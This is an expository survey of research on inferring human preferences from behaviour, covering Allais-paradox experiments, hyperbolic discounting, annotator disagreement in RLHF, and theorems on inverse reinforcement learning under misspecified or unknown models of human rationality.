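In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that together conflict with expected utility theory. In the usual version, a person chooses between gambles A and B, and then separately between gambles C and D. The outcome of each gamble depends on which of 100 tickets she draws.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
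|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B requires

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing)

and preferring D to C requires the opposite, so no utility function allows both. The choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, a relative of the independence axiom, which tells people to ignore any outcome that two options share. Here tickets 12–100 are irrelevant to both choices. According to *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the pattern is robust for large gains in the standard presentation, but results are mixed when researchers vary the presentation.

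In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would correct such choices on reflection, as Savage had corrected his own. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices of this kind, read an argument for choosing the other way and then chose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern.

The result held up when 147 people at the University of Osnabrück took the test for real money. The share who violated the principle was about 41 percent both before and after they read an argument. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle to obey it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it violated it after reading Allais's. The arguments did change the kind of violation. Allais's pattern and its opposite were about equally common beforehand, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and 11 showed the opposite.

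Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before having them make choices, and reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. The sure-thing principle was one that 83 percent wanted to follow, but three quarters of these people then violated it. Given a chance to resolve the conflict, 34 percent of the violators changed their choices and 16 percent gave up the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified this procedure and found less support for the axioms. About a quarter of participants made violations that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70 percent of these violations were intentional.

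The experiments give different pictures of how many violations are mistakes, but no experiment suggests that all of them are or that none are. An assistant would therefore override some considered preferences if it "corrected" every Allais choice, and preserve some choices that people regret if it corrected none. Slovic and Tversky's method provides some evidence about which violations are mistakes, because it records what people do after thinking about an objection.

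### Preferences that change as the date approaches

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a preference that changes over time. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting a day for the extra $10.

Ordinary discounting at a fixed rate γ cannot produce this change, because the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, however far away the two payments are. *Hyperbolic discounting* instead divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures impatience. With k = 1, the present values are:

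| | $100 | $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 days before | 10 | 10 |
| On the day | 100 | 55 |

Such reversals make it hard to infer a person's preferences from her choices. An assistant that watched this person only on the day of payment would conclude that she was very impatient, and one that helped her plan a month ahead would conclude the opposite. The example does not show how common such reversals are.

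### Disagreement among annotators

The experiments so far concern inconsistency within one person. RLHF usually pools the judgements of many people, who also disagree with each other. The annotators who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

This figure has at least two explanations. All the annotators might share one utility function and pick the better answer with probability 0.84, so two of them would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Or they might make no mistakes, but 16 percent of them might have the opposite preference. A Bradley-Terry reward model computes the same difference in score in both cases, log(0.84/0.16) or about 1.7. Training on this score gives everyone the answer they prefer if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but gives 16 percent of people the answer they like less if it comes from different preferences.

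Developers could distinguish noise from differences in taste by showing each annotator the same comparison twice. Noisy annotators would contradict themselves on about 27 percent of the repeats, while annotators with firm but different tastes would never do so. Real disagreement probably comes from both. Repeating comparisons would not reveal a bias that all annotators share.

### Inference with the right model of the bias

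Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that infers preferences from behavior while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They tested it on a simulated diner walking through a small town to a restaurant. A donut shop lies on the short route to a vegetarian cafe. A *naive* diner sets out for the cafe, not expecting to be tempted, and stops for a donut on the way. A *sophisticated* diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The system models both types, as well as diners who are only noisily rational, and computes which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases make the observed routes likely.

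In one test, the diner ate at the donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the longer route. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers that he prefers donuts and must treat the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' system gave a 59 percent probability that he prefers the cafe, because the longer route can be explained as a way to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements rather than with a known utility function. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought that the diner preferred the cafe, which is hard to distinguish from an even split in so small a sample. In another experiment, 120 people who first saw evidence that the diner liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of his routes. Another 71 people saw no such evidence and did not know whether his beliefs were accurate. They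 more often suggested that he did not know a nearer donut shop was open, or that he thought a closed noodle shop was open. The system ranked the explanations in a similar way, so its inferences resemble those of ordinary people, who might also be wrong about the diner.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight types of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They chose the true reward functions themselves, so they could measure error directly. Their main measure was *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the inference gives to the true function. Lower is better, and a log loss of zero means the inference gave the true function a probability of 1.

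When the system knew the type and strength of the bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight types of bias were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who strongly likes speed leaves the road to overtake, which reveals her preference.

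| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | True reward from optimising the inferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 | 86% |

The first column of results comes from one inference method and the other two from another. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing at random would give a log loss of log 4, or 1.39. By that standard, the system learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Optimising this poor estimate still gave 86 percent of the available reward, and the most accurate estimate did not produce the best driving. As in the example of the two assistants serving dinner, error in Û and loss of true utility are different quantities.

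### Inference with a wrong model

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference assuming everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The results were sometimes worse than if the system had kept its initial beliefs, which would score log 64, or about 4.16, with 64 equally likely functions. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann model assumes she saw both, so it infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

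A rough account of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Systems that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, heavy discounting of future rewards and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model of human behaviour becomes less accurate. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning a task. They measured the behavioural model's error by KL divergence and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. In every test, a small error in the model led to a small error in the reward. They also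 prove that specially constructed biases can make a small model error produce a large reward error, but none of the natural biases they simulated did so.

Hong and colleagues then tested the method on real people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled pilots would infer the wrong location. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten players and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot to create better and worse behavioural models. The closer the model was to the players' behaviour, the more accurately the system located the pad.

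This result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method. Each improved model moved directly towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas researchers revising a theory of human error do not know which changes will make it more accurate. The unknown reward was also a single number, the horizontal position of the pad. The results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, who tested larger mistakes. Together, the two experiments suggest that inference still works when the behavioural model is approximately correct but can fail badly when the model omits a major bias. Neither experiment shows how closely current models match ordinary human behaviour outside a game.

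### Learning the bias from data

A system could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as an adjustable planner and tested it on 12 simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards in some squares. One was perfectly rational, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The other six were noisy versions of these. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect by using it, so 100 percent means no regret.

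| Behavioural model | Average of 12 people | Perfectly rational person | Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned from a near-rational starting point | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |

Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption, but it lost precision because a neural network plans only approximately. With an exact planner that assumed rationality, the inferred function yielded 98.1 percent of the available reward for the perfectly rational person. However, the exact planner averaged only 71.9 percent over all 12 people, because it failed almost completely on some of the noisy ones. The results are therefore more favorable to learning than Shah and colleagues suggest when they conclude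 that the loss of precision outweighs the benefit.

Both methods of learning needed help. One used 7,000 examples in which the system already knew the reward. The other began with a network that imitated a perfectly rational planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Without this starting point, the second method collapsed. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each combination of planner and reward function predicted the person's moves on new grids, which makes the failure especially instructive. For the perfectly rational person, the results were:

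| Method | Available reward obtained | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes rationality | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, near-rational start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost nothing of value. A developer who checked only the predictions would therefore choose the worst of the three methods, so the last row is an actual case of the problem Christiano described. The exact planner's low prediction score overstates its errors, because several moves are often equally good and the planner may pick a different one from the person.

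### Simulated choosers and real people

Shah and colleagues could discover this failure because they had written the true reward functions. Chan and colleagues explain why they did not use real people. To score an inference about a person, researchers would need to know her reward function. They could ask her or infer it from other behaviour, but either method requires an assumption about her biases. If that assumption were wrong, an inference that made the same mistake could score highly.

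Games such as Lunar Lander avoid part of this difficulty by giving players a goal, which is to land on the pad. Researchers still have to assume that players are trying to land there, and a player who enjoys crashing has a different utility function from the one in the rules. An assigned goal is also a poor substitute for the preferences that matter most, such as how a person weighs her health against her enjoyment of food.

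Large data sets do not remove the problem either. The Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust describe learned from real trips and improved its recommendations, but it had no record of each driver's true utility function to compare with the estimate. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, warn that a model can match people's routes without recovering their preferences. They say that testing recovery requires either data generated from a known utility function or an intervention, such as a new toll or a road closure. An intervention can expose an estimate that makes false predictions in new conditions, but it is less useful for detecting a stable bias, which could produce the same mistake before and after the toll.

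The simulated people also differ from those in the laboratory experiments in that each has one fixed reward function and a bias that the researchers can write as an equation. None of them prices a bet differently because of a social security number or is still undecided about how to weigh two values. Success with simulated people therefore shows that a method can recover a utility function when one exists and the account of the bias is good enough. The student in the laboratory chose the safe bet three times but priced the long shot higher three times, so nobody can calculate the error in an estimate of his utility function without first deciding whether his choices or his prices express what he wants.

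## Theorems on inference when a model of the person is assumed

A theorem can cover every possible utility function, so proving it doesn't require knowing a real person's function. Theorists usually assume that the learning system is given the person's whole policy and a definite behavioural model, advantages that no real system has. They then ask what the system can learn if the model is right, and what happens if the model is slightly wrong.

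### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met the first difficulty when they introduced IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they assumed that a person behaves optimally and worked out every reward function under which her behaviour is optimal. Some of these functions are useless. The simplest example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is the function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

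An assistant also cannot learn most of a person's ranking from perfect behaviour. If Alice always takes the healthy ice cream, the assistant learns that it is her favourite but not whether she prefers vegetables to ordinary ice cream. If she is instead noisily rational with β = 1, and the three foods have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, she takes them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. The assistant can then infer the whole ranking and the size of each gap from how often she takes each food.

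Decisions that unfold over several steps add an ambiguity that even slips do not remove. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. The other is *potential-based shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the rewards to

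R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives γΦ when she enters a state and loses Φ when she leaves it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γΦ and the two cancel. Over a whole course of events, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which she cannot affect. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other addition to the rewards may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

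Suppose Alice is at her desk and can go straight to lunch or go to the gym first. Her discount rate is 0.9. The gym is a chore, but she enjoys lunch more afterwards. The table shows her true rewards and two shaped versions. The gym has a potential of 10 in one version and 100 in the other, and all other states have a potential of zero.

| | True rewards | Potential 10 | Potential 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
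| Desk to lunch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Desk to gym | −1 | 8 | 89 |
| Gym to lunch | 6 | −4 | −94 |
| Total by way of the gym, γ = 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Total by way of the gym, γ = 0.91 | 4.46 | 4.36 | 3.46 |

At γ = 0.9, the gym route beats going straight to lunch by 0.4 in every column, so with β = 1 Alice goes to the gym first on 60 percent of days whichever column is true. An assistant could not tell, however long it watched her, whether she dislikes the gym and loves the lunch or the reverse.

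Chance creates a further ambiguity. Suppose Alice can walk to work, which is worth 1 to her, or take a bus that is on time half the time. A punctual bus is worth 4 and a late one 0, so the bus is worth 2 on average. The average would also be 2 if a punctual bus were worth −96 and a late one 100. Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average is called *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state.

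Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. In later work, they proved that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy determines her reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution. The policy also determines the scale if the assistant knows β.

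The ambiguity is therefore harmless if the assistant uses the function in the environment where it learned it, because every function that fits Alice's behaviour ranks all policies as her true function does. If the assistant instead assumes that Alice is perfectly rational, it recovers her best policies but usually not the order of the rest. It recovers all the best policies only if Alice takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If she always chose the same one of two equally good actions, the assistant would wrongly infer that she preferred it.

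### Using the function in a new environment

The guarantee fails when the environment or the discount rate changes. At a rate of 0.91 (last row of the table), Alice's true rewards still favor going to the gym first, but the function with a potential of 100 values that route at 3.46, less than the 4 for going straight to lunch. An assistant that had learned this function would tell her to skip the gym. Changing the discount rate from γ₁ to γ₂ shifts the value of the route by (γ₁ − γ₂) times the potential, so any change in the rate, however small, can reverse the recommendation if the potential is large enough.

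Designers could easily make such a change on purpose, for example to give an assistant Alice's tastes but more patience than she has.

The bus example has the same problem. If the company gets 51 percent of its buses to run on time, the true value of taking the bus rises to 2.04. The function that rewards lateness gives it a value of 0.04, so the assistant has Alice walk to work. Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right may slide diagonally. Two reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for going right on this floor. If the floor is not slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

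Economists often infer preferences to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market, where the tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied. Researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate lower rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could benefit most Danes and still raise revenue. Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that observed choices alone cannot justify such a prediction, even if it is correct. Part of the support has to come from assumptions about what consumers' preferences look like.

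Observing a person in several environments can help. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. If the assistant also sees how often Alice takes the bus when 90 percent of buses are on time, it can work out that the bus is then worth 3.6 to her. With x for the value of a punctual bus and y for a late one, it has two equations:

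0.5x + 0.5y = 2

0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6

The only solution is x = 4 and y = 0, the true values. But the assistant needs observations from conditions that differ in the right way, and these may not exist for the most important decisions.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Measuring the error in an estimate requires a measure of distance between reward functions. Ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, can be badly misleading, although it is the obvious choice. Alice's utilities of 3, 2 and 1 are at a distance of 34 from 30, 20 and 10, even though both sets rank every policy the same way. Utilities of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 are less than 0.01 away from their negatives, which rank every policy in the opposite order.

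Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2021, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores differences that do not affect which policies are better, and a small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret. EPIC takes no account of how actions lead to outcomes in a particular environment. Its successor is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse and colleagues introduced in *STARC* (2023). The calculation has three steps:

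1. *Remove shaping and S′-redistribution.* Choose any fixed policy and let V(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s onwards. Replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
2. *Remove scale.* Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero.
3. *Measure.* Take half the straight-line distance between the two results, so that the answer lies between 0 and 1.

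In the gym example with γ = 0.9, if the fixed policy is to go straight to lunch, the first step turns all three columns of the table into the same numbers: 0 for desk to lunch, 0.4 for desk to gym and 0 for gym to lunch. These numbers keep only what Alice's behaviour reveals, which is that going to the gym first is better by 0.4.

For a single choice among foods, the first step is to subtract the average. The two assistants that served Alice dinner show how much the choice of measure matters. One assigned utilities of 1, 2 and 1, as if she liked all ice cream equally, while the other assigned −50 to ordinary ice cream and the correct utilities to the other foods.

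| | Healthy ice cream | Vegetables | Ordinary ice cream | Straight-line distance from U | STARC distance from U | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, standardised | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | | | |
| "All ice cream is the same" | −0.41 | 0.82 | −0.41 | 2 | 0.71 | 100% |
| "Ordinary ice cream is terrible" | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.82 | 51 | 0.25 | 48% |

The last column gives Alice's loss as a share of the gap between her best and worst dinners. The assistant that treats all ice cream as the same could replace healthy ice cream with ordinary ice cream every night, and Alice would lose the whole gap. The other assistant serves the right food when all three are in the house, but it ranks vegetables every night above a plan with healthy ice cream on 98 nights out of 100 and ordinary ice cream on the other two. By her utilities, Alice would lose an average of 0.96 of the gap per night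 if it served the vegetables instead.

Worst-case loss of this kind is what STARC distance tracks. Let J be the true expected total and d the STARC distance between the true and learned functions. Suppose a system moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that the learned function ranks at least as high. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ K × (highest J − lowest J) × d

and for at least one such move

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ k × (highest J − lowest J) × d

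The constants K and k are positive and depend on the environment, but not on the two reward functions. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and the lower bound means that whenever the distance is large, a large loss is possible. In the example, the worst-case loss is 1.4 times the distance for one assistant and 1.9 times for the other. *STARC* also proves that any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better measure of this kind of regret.

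A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, puts the distance between almost all pairs of reward functions close to 0.5. That figure looks too low, because two unrelated functions are roughly at right angles, which gives a distance of 0.71 by the formula. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Even at 0.5, an estimate has missed much of what the person wants.

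Skalse and Abate used this measure to state the problem of new environments more exactly. If the discount rate or the transition probabilities change by any amount, then among all the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well, there are two whose distance from each other is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. For discount rates, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

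### When the behavioural model is wrong

The results so far assume that the assistant's model of how Alice chooses is true. Skalse and Abate also identified exactly which errors in the model are harmless. Their rule applies to any model that would identify an equivalent reward function if it were true. An error is harmless when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. For example, suppose the assistant assumes β = 1 but Alice's β is 2. She behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and rewards twice as large, and doubling the rewards does not change the ranking of policies.

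They applied the rule to perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and a third common model, *maximum causal entropy*, under which a person seeks reward and also gets a bonus, with weight α, for keeping her choices random. The bonus captures a sensible kind of caution. For example, a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that she could miss.

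| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best policy right | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking is ambiguous even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action is always the most frequent | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong α |

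The entry for Boltzmann rationality and the best policy is the most encouraging, because Alice's mistakes can follow any pattern as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often in each situation. The condition fails for mistakes that most people make, such as the one in the Linda problem, and for a naive diner who stops for a donut on most of his trips to the cafe.

The ranking of all policies is much easier to get wrong, because β has to be the same in every situation. Suppose Alice makes one decision each morning, where the better option is worth 1 more to her, and one each evening, where it is worth 1.5 more. If she is alert in the morning (β = 2) and tired in the evening (β = 1), an assistant that assumes β = 1 throughout infers gaps of 2 and 1.5. It still identifies the better option in each case. But if it can help with only one decision a day, it will choose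 the morning one, even though the evening one matters more to her.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose Alice discounts at 0.9, but the assistant believes she discounts at 0.91. It sees that she values the gym route at 4.4 and looks for rewards that explain this. A reward of −86.6 for going to the gym and 100 for the lunch afterwards fits exactly, since −86.6 + 0.91 × 100 = 4.4. While the assistant also plans with 0.91, the errors in the rate and the rewards cancel, and it recommends the gym. If a programmer then corrects the rate to 0.9 but keeps the inferred rewards, the route's value falls to 3.4, and the assistant tells Alice to skip the gym.

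A small mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, or about Alice's beliefs on this, has the same effect. If she thinks half the buses are on time but the assistant assumes she thinks 51 percent are, it can explain her choices by giving a punctual bus a value of 100 and a late one −100. At the correct 50 percent, these values give the bus an expected value of zero, and walking looks better.

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however small either mistake is. They find the result about discounting surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely tell afterwards which rate a person used.

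These results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The difference arises partly because Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward by squared distance, and partly because a guarantee must cover the worst reward function that fits the data, while an experiment reports only the one the algorithm found. Their Lunar Lander test had a single unknown position, so the algorithm had few strange reward functions to choose from. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues' theorems assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and that many of them need a technical condition that may not hold in practice.

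One of Skalse and Abate's negative results is less alarming than it sounds. They prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a STARC distance of almost 1. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. If Alice prefers healthy ice cream to vegetables by 0.01, she chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. An assistant would need to watch about 160,000 dinners to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. But if it guesses wrong, Alice loses 0.01 per dinner. The STARC distance is large because it compares that loss with the range of her utilities, which is also tiny. Excluding small reward functions does not block the proof, because shaping can make the rewards larger without making Alice's preference stronger. Her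 loss in her own units is still small.

### Fitting one function to many people

RLHF usually makes a different modelling error by treating the pooled comparisons of many people as if they came from one person. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take the population's average utility as the target and show how this error affects its estimation when people differ in how strongly they feel.

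Suppose a company wants to recommend one sauce to all its customers. For 70 percent of them, a peanut sauce is worth 1 more than a plain one. For the other 30 percent, it is worth 4 less. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the plain sauce is better on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, customers who like peanuts choose the peanut sauce 73 percent of the time and the others choose it 2 percent of the time. Overall, the peanut sauce wins 52 percent of comparisons, so a standard reward model gives it the higher score. If the 30 percent disliked peanuts a hundred times as much, the peanut sauce would still win 51 percent of comparisons, although its average value relative to the plain sauce would fall to −119.3.

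A comparison records which option a person chose but not how much she cared. Someone who chooses plain sauce over peanut sauce 98 percent of the time can hardly choose it more often, however much worse the peanut sauce becomes for her. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, Aouad and colleagues prove that the standard method computes a weighted average of people's utilities, with each person's weight equal to the average variance of her choices. A choice made with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at 73 percent and 0.02 at 98 percent, so people with firm opinions get less weight.

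The *sign estimator* changes only the loss function used in training. The standard loss fits how often people prefer each option. The sign estimator instead chooses the function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, so only the majority's preference in each pair matters. This recovers the order of the average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the other. Symmetry makes the population split evenly between two options with the same average utility, so when one option has a higher average, more than half the choices go to it.

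The sauce example is not symmetric, and the sign estimator gets it wrong too, because a majority of choices favour the peanut sauce. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover average utility in general from comparisons like these. They argue that symmetry is a mild assumption because it holds in the model economists most often use for varied preferences. The assumption seems least plausible where a minority has much at stake, as with an allergy, which is also where the error does the most harm.

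In another test, on simulated people modelled on real users and without imposing symmetry, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 degrees to 41, and the share of comparisons on which the estimate disagreed with the population from 12 percent to 8. This is a useful gain for such a small change to the training procedure, though 41 degrees is still a large error.

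The utility function being estimated depends on an assumption about noise. Aouad and colleagues' model assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so it treats a person who chooses very consistently as having strong preferences, when she might only be careful. As with Alice's β, comparisons alone cannot separate strength of preference from care, and here the difference affects how much weight each person's wishes get relative to others'.

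### What the theorems assume

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, a single person, and complete knowledge of her policy. The negative results are stronger because of this last assumption, since they hold even when there is no more data to collect about her policy. The positive results are weaker, since a real system would have incomplete knowledge and do worse. The restriction to finite environments probably matters little for the negative results, because a small example with a desk, a gym and a lunch is enough to produce a reversal.

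The choice of behavioural models is a more serious limit. All three models use a fixed discount rate and leave out risk aversion. Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion to future work. Their theorems about transition probabilities do extend to any model in which only an action's average reward matters, which covers many models but not a person whose choices depend on how the outcomes are spread around the average.

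The theorems also focus on the worst case. The strange functions in the examples fit Alice's behaviour, but a sensible algorithm might never choose them. Suppose the algorithm prefers small rewards. To explain why she values the gym route at 4.4, it would choose about 2.4 for going to the gym and 2.2 for the lunch afterwards, and this function still recommends the gym at a discount rate of 0.91. Skalse and Abate show why such a preference does not restore the guarantee on its own. If Alice's true rewards were 89 and −94, the algorithm would choose the same small numbers and wrongly recommend the gym at 0.91.

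A preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple. When Skalse and Abate restrict both the true function and the estimate to the same limited set, some of the negative results disappear. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, for instance, nobody can shift reward between the outcomes of a bus ride, and the main argument about transition probabilities no longer applies. But Alice cares whether the bus is late, so her true function is outside that set. An assistant that only saw her choose when half the buses were on time could not learn this from her behaviour, because a flat value of 2 for taking the bus would fit every choice she made.

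## Theorems on inference when the person's rationality is unknown

The theorems in the previous section assume that the assistant has a model of how Alice chooses, even if the model is slightly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant without such a model. It knows what Alice would do in every situation, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

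"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person, Alice, as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. A pair is *compatible* with Alice's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem says that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns Alice's policy whatever reward function it receives. Nothing Alice does can rule out any reward function, then. When the behavioural model is known, watching her in new environments can reduce the remaining ambiguity, but it doesn't help here because her policy already covers every environment.

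### Five explanations of one habit

Suppose Alice eats vegetables when she is rested and ice cream when she is tired. A reasonable explanation is that she always wants vegetables but gives in to temptation when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs that fit any behaviour and show how to reverse any explanation that fits. The table applies their method to Alice, with rewards between −1 and 1. The last column gives her loss over one rested and one tired evening if the assistant acts on that row's explanation but the reasonable one is true.

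| Explanation | Planner | Rested: vegetables, ice cream | Tired: vegetables, ice cream | Assistant serves (rested, tired) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Best option when rested, worst when tired | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Vegetables, vegetables | 0 |
| Indifferent | Same habit whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything | 0 to 4 |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Vegetables, ice cream | 2 |
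| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Ice cream, vegetables | 2 |
| Negative of reasonable | Worst option when rested, best when tired | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Ice cream, ice cream | 4 |

Under the indifferent explanation, Alice wants nothing and acts from habit. Under the greedy one, she gets a point for whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward function, and the two negations cancel. All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but together they support every possible menu.

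An assistant with no way to choose among them can't promise much. Reversing all the rewards turns the best menu into the worst, so for any policy π that the assistant follows

(regret of π under R) + (regret of π under −R) = (highest J under R) − (lowest J under R)

At least one of the two regrets is half the range or more. The range in the example is 4, the largest possible for two evenings with rewards between −1 and 1, so the assistant cannot guarantee a loss below 2. It could achieve the best possible guarantee by tossing a coin every evening, without having watched Alice. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general bound in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human behaviour.

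### Why simplicity does not help

Similar theorems hold elsewhere in machine learning, where the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They give two reasons why Occam's razor does not rule out the degenerate pairs.

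A planner and reward function that together produce Alice's policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the rewards", to output the policy. The degenerate pairs are also hardly more complex than the policy. To build the greedy pair, for instance, a programmer takes the policy, adds a reward of one point for doing what it says, and adds a planner that picks the action that earns the most points.

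Suppose that the shortest program for Alice's policy is a million bits long and that each such instruction takes at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits. The three degenerate pairs each need at most three extra instructions, for a total of at most 1,000,300 bits, so they are all within 400 bits of the simplest pair.

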